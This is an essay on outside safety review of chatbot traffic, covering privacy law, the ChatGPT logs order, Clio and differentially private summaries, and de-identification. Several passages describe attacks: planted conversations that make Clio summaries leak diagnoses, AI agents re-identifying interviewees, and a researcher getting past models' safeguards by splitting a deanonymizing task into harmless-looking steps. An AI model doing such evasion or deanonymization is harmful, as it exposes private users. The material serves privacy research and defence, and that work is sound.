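Even when the data are coded, the developer must still tell users who receives their data. Listing independent safety reviewers as recipients in the privacy notice would cover future conversations but not those already collected. This problem lasts about a month for API text that the developer deletes after 30 days, but it can last years for consumer chats that stay in a user's history. Regulators are less affected because authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law do not count as recipients for this purpose.

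Because of the SRB's safeguards, the EDPS used none of its corrective powers and only recommended a better notice next time. A developer that took similar care with a small sample might receive the same treatment but could not count on it.

### Attempts to change the test

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that could identify someone would not necessarily be personal under the amendment. That might have made coded conversations easier to share. In a joint opinion in February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the amendment, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and didn't match the Court's case law.

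The member states' governments sided with the regulators in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. According to White, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the two institutions must agree before any change becomes law. As of late October 2026, the definition that the Court interpreted was still in force.

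The Council also wants new safeguards that would permit the use of sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification. White mentions no similar proposal for outside safety review. If none is added, European law could give clearer permission for training a model on people's medical conversations than for checking the model's answers in them.

The EDPB's draft was open for comment until 30 October, so its details may change. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis highlights the draft's advice that organizations reassess anonymized data periodically, because re-identification techniques improve (*Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines*, 2026). A reviewer who keeps transcripts for several years as evidence would have to repeat the assessment.

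### American law and the promises it enforces

American limits come from several laws and depend more on the developer's own wording. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer the public electronic messaging, or remote storage and processing, from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications. Exceptions include consent and disclosures needed to provide the service or protect the provider's rights or property.

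The Act was written for messages between people and for files kept on someone else's computer, so how it applies to a chatbot is debatable. A developer could argue that it is the addressee of a user's prompt and may therefore consent to disclosing it. The user could reply that the developer is storing and processing the text on the user's behalf. Clear consent from users would avoid the dispute, but a vague clause deep in the terms of service might not be enough.

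The Act restricts the sharing of records about communications less than the sharing of their contents. A provider may generally give such records to a private party, but not to a government body without legal process or an exception. A private auditor could therefore receive the number of requests on each route, which is most of what it needs to check whether safeguards cover all traffic. It is less clear whether the auditor could receive classifier labels, because the Act's definition of contents includes information about what a message means, and a label indicating that a user asked about nerve agents seems to fit that definition.

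State privacy laws add further conditions. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets a business share personal information with a service provider under a written contract that limits its use. An independent reviewer may instead be a third party, and the developer would then have to ensure that the exchange doesn't count as a sale, which users can refuse. Independence may therefore make sharing harder in California, whereas it can help under the EDPB's draft. California also excludes de-identified information if the business takes reasonable precautions, publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients by contract to do the same. The precautions are again difficult to take with free text.

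Privacy policies have legal force too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act, and breaking a privacy promise can be deceptive. If a developer tells users that only a small group of approved staff can open their conversations, showing a random sample to outsiders would break that promise. Business customers can also enforce their contracts in court. A developer can change its promises for future conversations, but applying the new terms to old ones without consent would invite the same accusation of deception.

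### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a computing threshold. From January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, whose requirements include following its own published safety framework (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

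The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It doesn't mention user conversations, so whether they are necessary depends on what the developer's framework promises. Dated records should be enough to check a promise to review flags within a day, but an auditor checking a claim about what a classifier detects could argue that a sample of unflagged text is necessary.

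This argument is stronger because the same section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Such risk includes expert-level help with weapons that could kill more than 50 people. The rule might well apply to the claim in the running example, and the audit covers compliance with the whole section. But a statement made in good faith doesn't break the rule if it was reasonable in the circumstances. So an auditor might examine how the developer arrived at its figure without testing the figure itself.

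Even if the Act is read broadly, an auditor's request doesn't override the Stored Communications Act or the GDPR, because the Act says its duties add to those under other laws and don't replace them. The Act also doesn't require developers to keep conversations for the auditor, so an auditor who comes once a year might find only a month of API text.

Developers may restrict how the auditor works, for example by forbidding notes and copies or requiring review on their premises. They may do so only to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. User privacy is not a permitted reason, although a developer could still cite its duties under privacy law.

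The state will see less than the auditor, because developers must send it only a redacted report and, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information examined, so the public should learn whether the auditor looked at real conversations, unless the developer redacts that part. According to DLA Piper, independent audits are also under consideration in Congress, in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

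### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A court has already given outsiders the right to a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for records of what ChatGPT had told its users. On 7 November 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk given the protections in place (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

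Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang relied on: the sample is a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the logs are de-identified, and a protective order controls how the parties may use them.

The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Conversations unrelated to the newspapers could still matter because OpenAI's defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A safety reviewer needs unflagged conversations for a similar reason.

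The sample of 20 million is more than six times the 3 million clean readings that the running example requires. It could test a claim of one in a million if it were a random sample of the right traffic and somebody could check it reliably. But the newspapers' lawyers are looking for something else, and the protective order allows them to use the sample only for the lawsuit.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, argues that neither de-identification nor the protective order is worth much. Its main objection is that people can often be re-identified from supposedly anonymous data, and that chat logs are especially revealing. This is a fair criticism of de-identification used alone. The protective order covers a different risk, since lawyers who misuse the logs would answer to a judge, but anyone who has read the logs will still know what was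 in them.

A voluntary reviewer has no court order. A court can compel a company to produce evidence, settle disputes about the sample and punish misuse. In a voluntary review, the developer decides whether to take part and usually what to provide, and it cannot tell users that a judge forced the disclosure. The OpenAI ruling also concerned what two opposing sides must exchange in a lawsuit, so it didn't establish that the company could have given the same logs to a safety institute on its own initiative. It is still an example of a court deciding that a large, de-identified sample under strict conditions can be an acceptable intrusion when the evidence matters enough.

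### When privacy is the reason and when it is an excuse

Developers that refuse access on privacy grounds often have good reason. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) separated names from comments and used a secure server, but it still broke the law because its privacy notice didn't mention one recipient of the comments. Conversations with a chatbot are far more intimate than comments on a bank valuation, and the people in a random sample have done nothing to prompt a review. Some users would probably stop asking about an abortion or a drug problem if they thought an auditor might read the question.

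But a company with something to hide would give the same reasons. The ChatGPT case is the closest thing to a public test. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) notes that OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million logs, then tried to produce only what the article calls "cherry-picked" conversations. This seems to weaken the privacy argument, since OpenAI would have chosen the search that determined what its opponents saw. But the narrower proposal would also have exposed far fewer unrelated people. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with both protecting users and hiding evidence, and the judges didn't need to decide between those motives. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

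Privacy law is a poor reason to refuse a reviewer a count of requests on each route, the results of invented test cases, or transcripts from the company's own experiments. A developer that withholds these as well as user data is probably protecting something other than its users. If it has legitimate trade secrets, it should say so, because a confidentiality agreement with the reviewer can protect them, though it would not inform users about the review.

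Developers also create some of the obstacles themselves. A company can't change the GDPR, but it can add outside reviewers to its privacy notice, set aside a protected random sample before deletion, and write its next business contracts to allow an audit. These steps take months, and some customers would object. Still, a developer that has cited its privacy policy for several years without trying to change it has a weaker excuse than one that discovered the problem recently.

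Anthropic already asks its consumer users whether it may train on their conversations, and it could also ask whether outside safety reviewers may read them. Conversations from users who agreed would be no use for measuring rare misuse, but they would include long, ordinary sessions in which a reviewer could check whether the model behaves as it did in tests.

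## Totals and summaries in place of conversations

A developer that cannot hand over conversations can still count them and share the totals. A figure that identifies nobody is not personal data under European law, so the developer can publish it or send it to a reviewer abroad. No outsider reads the conversations, but the reviewer has to trust every step the developer took to produce the figure.

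### How conversations become categories

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented system for reporting totals and summaries in place of conversations, which Anthropic built and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details. A second model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts them into groups. For each group, a larger model reads 50 answers from inside it and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description that fit only the first set. Under the minimum group size rule, software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model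 reads the remaining descriptions and removes those that contain private information.

This processing is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so at 2024 prices a developer could process all 300 million conversations in the running example for about $146,000.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category, out of 20 broad ones. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the invented conversations worse.

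Even a much lower error rate would make a count of rare misuse unreliable. If the labelling model wrongly put 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations into a weapons category, it would add about 3,000 conversations to a category that should hold at most 300.

Clio is better at showing where a classifier is weak. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A reviewer could learn a lot from this comparison without opening a transcript, though it measures one model's judgment against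 another's.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it keeps the small groups of conversations that the system otherwise removes, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorized staff trace results to individual accounts. Outsiders get the version without these groups, which is less suited to finding misuse.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behavior is absent and that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In 2026 Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups. If the traffic in the running example included 300 harmful conversations, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.25 of them. Running Clio on all the traffic would cover all 300, but they would form a visible group only if they resembled one another and came from enough accounts.

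### Attacks on the summaries

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy with a model that rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information (a rating of 1 or 2). After the first summary this fell to about 1.5%, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Clio's final privacy check also relies on a model's judgment, so both the check and the test could miss the same leaks.

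In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found leaks of this kind when they attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves, using 1,000 public chats and invented medical conversations as targets. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations designed to make the published summary reveal the diagnosis. An AI model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of targets.

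When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker confidently named a disease for 17% of targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not designed for. Larger pools of chats protected most people. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attack succeeded on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

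The most worrying result for Anthropic is that the final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating because the model treated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify users from the summaries released from its 2026 pilot. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Anthropic also considered attacks using planted conversations and judged them possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling dates only after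 a study, the planted text would have to survive random sampling, and staff read every description before release.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations. Anthropic's argument seems stronger for small samples. If Anthropic sampled 250,000 of 300 million conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 60,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have a 1 in 1,200 chance of being included. There would be no such protection if a developer summarized all its traffic, as a reviewer looking for rare misuse would want.

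Other developers' systems may leak less because they produce less text. OpenAI's system sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think planted chats could push a small group over that minimum, but they have not tested this.

### Adding noise to a count

A minimum group size also doesn't stop readers from working out a withheld count by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the developer withholds the remaining category, it must contain one conversation. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person.

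Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way, by adding random noise to results before publication. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

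Here epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often one in a million or less. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person was in the data.

If one person can change a count by at most one, the developer can meet this definition by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The curve's height at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding one person shifts the curve by at most one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The standard deviation is √2/ε.

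Suppose the developer in the running example publishes its 240 confirmed cases in this way. The cases fall into 40 groups of 6, one group for each way of disguising a request for weapons help.

| ε | Most that one record can multiply a result's probability | Standard deviation of the noise | Published total, 95% of the time | Published size of a group of 6, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
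| 0.01 | 1.01 | 141 | −60 to 540 | −294 to 306 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14 | 210 to 270 | −24 to 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 237 to 243 | 3 to 9 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.14 | 240 | 6 |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the total remains fairly useful. If the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, a published total between 210 and 270 implies between about 263 and 338 harmful conversations. That range is too wide to show whether the true number is below 300, but it would usually rule out 400.

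However, the reviewer would learn roughly how many people had got past the safeguards but nothing about how they did it. A minimum group size of 50 would remove all 40 groups, and without the minimum, a group of 6 would look much like an empty one.

Each additional figure also weakens the protection. If the developer publishes the total and the table of groups, each at an epsilon of 0.1, the combined epsilon is 0.2. It could publish only the table and let the reviewer add up the groups, but the sum of the 40 separate errors would have a standard deviation of about 89.

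These figures assume that each person accounts for at most one case. A determined attacker might account for ten, and hiding the attacker's presence at an epsilon of 0.1 would take ten times as much noise, as in the table's first row. The developer could count people instead of conversations, but the safety claim is about conversations.

### Differentially private summaries

Adding noise to a paragraph is harder than adding it to a number. Urania, from Google researchers, solves this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final descriptions. It groups the conversations with a noisy version of k-means, then counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. The writing model receives only the most common keywords.

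Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified Clio. As they lowered the epsilon for the grouping step from 10 to 2 and also tightened the privacy setting for keyword counts, Urania's coverage of those topics fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Noise can also lift an empty group above the minimum size. Urania then gives that group random keywords, so a reviewer could investigate a topic that no user had raised.

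Even weak differential privacy made the CLIOPATRA attack less reliable. With Claude models and an epsilon of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. An epsilon that high guarantees almost no privacy in the worst case, but the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the summary.

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google's newer system in October, which avoids the noisy grouping step. A model extracts keywords from every document, the system adds noise to the keyword counts and discards the rare ones, and a model proposes topics from the keywords that remain. Stronger privacy then makes the topics broader rather than incoherent. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, without any information from the documents.

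Calliope looks like an improvement over Urania for studying ordinary use. It did better overall in side-by-side comparisons, although the tests used material such as banking questions and film reviews, not chatbot logs. It will be little help to a reviewer looking for rare misuse, because it deliberately discards rare keywords. Both systems protect single conversations, not everything one person has written, and both teams list protecting whole users as future work.

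### Choices the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer who receives accurate, private totals still depends on the categories somebody chose. Anthropic tells the pilot's researchers that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each. Clio's instructions also slightly favor group names that describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. For these reasons, Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is.

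Those errors exaggerate harm, which is not in Anthropic's interest, but a developer could also choose categories that hide harm. For example, if it divided questions about nerve agents among chemistry homework, pest control and fiction, each category would be defensible, but the table would have no row for weapons.

Clio's accuracy figures for topics also do not apply to other questions. Anthropic says that it did not validate questions about users' emotions or Claude's behavior, the subject of many safety claims, in the original tests, and that nobody should cite the published figures for them.

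The developer also decides what to remove. In the pilot, Anthropic altered or withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, which covered 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. It shared most descriptions of misuse but held back those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. That is sensible for a public release, but someone reviewing the safeguards would want those groups most.

Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on public chats, which they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

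### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis, but outsiders had no way to check the published rates.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
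| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, these small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the weekly numbers at about 560,000 people who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million who had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

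To get its figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside mental-health experts review its definitions, and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. It called the results initial estimates that might change materially. In a footnote, it acknowledged accepting some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

The post does not give the detector's false alarm rate or the share of real cases it catches. With rates this low, those two numbers could change the estimate severalfold. Suppose a detector flags 700 of every million users, or 0.07%. If it catches 80% of real cases but also flags 0.05% of healthy users, about 500 of the 700 are false alarms and the true number of cases is about 250. If it raises no false alarms but catches only half the real cases, the true number is 1,400.

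The unit also makes comparison difficult. A weekly share of users doesn't show whether the same 1.2 million people are counted every week or different people each time, and neither column gives a share of conversations.

OpenAI also reported that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. It published no starting rate for real traffic, so a reader can't work out how many people in crisis still got a bad answer. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another on what counted as a bad answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

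OpenAI chose the definitions, ran the detector and decided what to publish. Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Anka Reuel, who complains about AI companies' usage reports in general: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Nothing here suggests that OpenAI made the numbers up, and a company trying to look good would be unlikely to disclose that more than a million of its users a week may be planning suicide.

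### Making a total easier to check

Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. The reviewer and the developer can agree in advance on the categories and the exact prompt, which should include an option for "nothing notable happened". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only to learn what each category contains.

The invented test cases that a reviewer would use to check a classifier can also be run through the whole process, from labelling to published total. These cases involve no real users, so the developer can report the result without adding noise or setting a minimum group size. OpenAI could have published the results of such a test alongside its mental-health rates.

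Broader groups can recover some of the lost pattern. If the developer combines the 40 groups of 6 into 4 groups of 60, all four exceed a minimum of 50, and at an epsilon of 0.1 each published size will usually be within 30 of the true size. The reviewer might then learn, for example, that most of the successful requests were framed as fiction, but not which kind of story worked.

The developer could publish the noisy table and give a reviewer more detail by showing them the exact one under a confidentiality agreement. Counts as small as 6 may still be personal data, so the legal conditions for sharing would apply, but a table exposes far less than 240 transcripts would.

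The developer can keep a list of codes for the conversations behind a figure so that a reviewer can trace it to its source. If the figure is based on 240 conversations, for example, someone can read a random 30 and check them against their labels. The check is independent only if that reader is from outside the company.

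## Transcripts with identities removed

Before an outside reviewer reads those 30 conversations, the developer can remove whatever identifies the people in them. The reviewer would still see what each user asked and what the model answered, which a table of totals would leave out. But names are only a small part of what identifies people in free text, and the reviewer often needs the other identifying details.

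### Five methods

In an invented message, Claire, a technician at a hospital in Lyon, writes that her supervisor, Dr Moreau, wants to know how long a toxin sample stays active in a freezer.

The simplest method is to mask names. Software looks for the names of people, places and organizations, phone numbers and so on, and replaces them with a blank or a label such as "[person]". The message now comes from a technician at an unnamed hospital in an unnamed city.

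The developer can instead replace each identifier with a code, so that Dr Moreau becomes Person 12 throughout and Claire's account becomes Account 803. Codes can also replace identifiers outside the text, such as payment card numbers and IP addresses. But codes keep the links between records, which help anyone trying to identify Claire, so used alone they may protect her less than masking does.

Changing personal details goes further, because a reader can't easily tell which details are real. Claire might become a pharmacist in Turin, for example. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) describes using a language model to make these substitutions on the data holder's own computers, so the raw text doesn't have to go to another company.

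A model can also rewrite the whole message to remove phrasing that could identify the user. In a version called iterative anonymization, a model guesses the user's age, job, location and other traits, rewrites the text that led to those guesses, and repeats this several times.

Finally, the developer can train a model on real conversations and have it write synthetic ones. No synthetic conversation belongs to a particular user, though the model may reproduce pieces of its training text. Applying differential privacy during training limits how much it reproduces.

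*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test assumed an attacker who knew three facts from a conversation, reworded from the original. Software used the facts to find the closest match in the altered data, and a model judged how much of the original information the match exposed.

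| Method | Attacker picks the right conversation | Original information still exposed | Coherence of the text, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 85% | 4.1 |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 82% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Removing details, then paraphrasing | 74% | 62% | 3.5 |
| Iterative anonymization | 65% | 54% | 3.5 |
| Synthetic text | No one-to-one match | 17% | 3.3 |
| Synthetic text with differential privacy (epsilon of 3) | No one-to-one match | 12% | 1.6 |

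Masking made little difference. Synthetic text exposed much less, but with strict differential privacy it was close to nonsense, so the remaining 12% may be mostly coincidence. Xin and colleagues generated the text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and newer models write better. But *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that one standard way of training with differential privacy still produced largely incoherent text from Reddit posts at an epsilon of 4 or below, though the paper's own method did better.

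Synthetic conversations would not be evidence of misuse even if the text were more fluent. Ponomareva, Xu and McMahan (2025) explain in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that differentially private synthetic data preserves the overall trends in its source, but a few hundred weapons conversations among 300 million are too few to be an overall trend. A reviewer who found a weapons conversation in the synthetic set couldn't conclude that any real user had written it, and finding none would be almost no evidence about the real traffic. A reviewer could still use synthetic conversations to try out an analysis before running it on real ones.

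### Identifying people from what remains

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Within a day, Tianshi Li, a researcher at Northeastern University, told the company that some participants could still be identified.

Li (2026) describes the attack in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and an AI agent with web search found the publication behind 6 of them. Some were theses, which identified the interviewee because they had only one author. A paper with several authors only narrowed the search. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless.

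Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair answer about consent if participants understood what they agreed to. Li doubts they did, partly because the interviewer told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

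*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check their identities. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal links, but left in employers, schools and interests. An agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. The attack cost $1 to $4 per profile.

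People who publish a link to their real name probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their targets much easier to find than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for other people, because nothing would make an agent guess more recklessly about them. Even if it does, a smaller share of the names would be right, because the agent would find fewer people. If it still made 25 mistakes but correctly identified only 25 people, half of its answers would be wrong.

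The same team ran its agent on 33 of the scientists in the Anthropic transcripts who had talked about their past research. The team judged 9 identifications correct and 2 wrong, and the agent refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The team had no list of participants, so it checked the matches by hand, and it says nobody can fully verify the accuracy of its results or Li's.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, avoided this problem by generating interviews for people they could name. They chose 822 people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit under their own identities. A model wrote an interview for each, patterned on Anthropic's and based on facts from the person's web pages. Human judges asked to tell these from real interviews were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

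Wen and Li then tried 15 model configurations, most with web search. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. For the six strongest configurations with search, 89% to 97% of high-confidence names were correct, so an attacker could mostly trust those names and discard the other guesses.

They tested defenses on 143 interviews, all of which at least one configuration had already identified. Masking names lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. The 85.3% covers only people already known to be identifiable, and few names were left to mask because Wen and Li had removed the direct identifiers earlier. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered average accuracy to 45.9%.

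Replacing true details with false ones cut the attackers' accuracy by more than half, to 34.2%, and no attacker succeeded on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some agents noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors. Wen and Li had the advantage of a list of the identifying facts behind each interview, which a developer would lack. A more practical method did almost as well. They used the attackers' searches to train a small model to predict risky passages, and removing those passages cut accuracy to 35.1%.

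The success rate was far lower on Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, where Wen and Li counted 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. A match generally counted only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, so the agent was consistent but could still have been wrong. The true number could also be higher, because Wen and Li used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of this work.

### Interviews about work and ordinary chats

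Interviews about work are unusually easy to trace. The opening question invites people to describe their jobs, and Wen and Li found that the agents' searches often drew on the answer. Professional work also leaves public records. In AgentDoxx, configurations identified an average of 51% of professors with high confidence, but only 6% of actors, who share film credits with many colleagues. A request to a chatbot for a pasta recipe gives an agent much less to search for.

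But a long chat history can hold far more information than an interview. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages, most often about jobs and education.

Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which users stated their own traits and asked the model to infer those traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The country score is less alarming than it sounds, because the model could place many Brazilians by their use of Portuguese. The model also misclassified nearly half of the women as men and put no one aged 45 or over in the right age group. Even correct guesses may not identify a user, since knowing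 that someone is a man in India leaves hundreds of millions of candidates.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on ordinary chats. A model screened 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and chose 30 that contained private matters. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths and gave all 30 to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person, a member of the researchers' own group, by combining the user's affiliation, research topic and rough location with the dates of career events.

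This doesn't mean that 1 in 30 chats is traceable. The researchers didn't know which sessions came from the same user, and the logs behind the successful case had at most 12 possible users. A researcher's career is also easy to look up. Ko and colleagues had more success with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They picked 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and an agent identified 10 of the people behind them.

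An attacker who knows the user, such as a former husband or a colleague, may not need the web because they may already know three facts about a conversation. With only three facts, the attacker in Xin and colleagues' study found the right conversation 82% of the time after masking. A reviewer is unlikely to know anyone in a random sample, but an excerpt in a published report could reach someone who knows the user.

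The risk therefore varies widely between conversations, and it's probably high for many of those most relevant to the weapons claim. Detailed questions about toxins and pathogens often come from scientists, whose publications make them easy to trace.

### Cheap searches and the legal test

European law doesn't treat coded text as personal data for a recipient if identifying people would be illegal, or would take so much time, money and labor that the real risk is insignificant. Developers can no longer rely much on the cost of identification to meet this test. At $1 to $4 per conversation, an attacker could try to identify people in all 5,000 conversations in a reviewer's sample for $5,000 to $20,000. At Li's price, the total would be less than $2,500.

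Those prices are per attempt, so if only 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded, each person found would cost $1,000 to $4,000, and the attacker would still have to separate the right names from the wrong ones. That might deter a curious individual, but not a company or a government. A developer could still argue that a particular reviewer has no motive to try and that success would be rare, but it would need evidence that success is rare, such as the results of its own attacks on the sample.

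Zaman and Garimella conclude that removing explicit identifiers doesn't make chat histories non-personal. They recommend controlled access, contracts that forbid re-identification and profiling, and continued testing. They inferred traits in their experiment, so it supports this conclusion less directly than the studies in which researchers identified people. Their recommendations still seem right. A developer would be prudent to assume that redacted transcripts are personal data for anyone who can search the web.

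Cutting off web access helps, but models can also identify people from training data. Three of the models in AgentDoxx named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without any search. Those interviewees had posted publicly under their own names, and training data would contain far less about most chatbot users.

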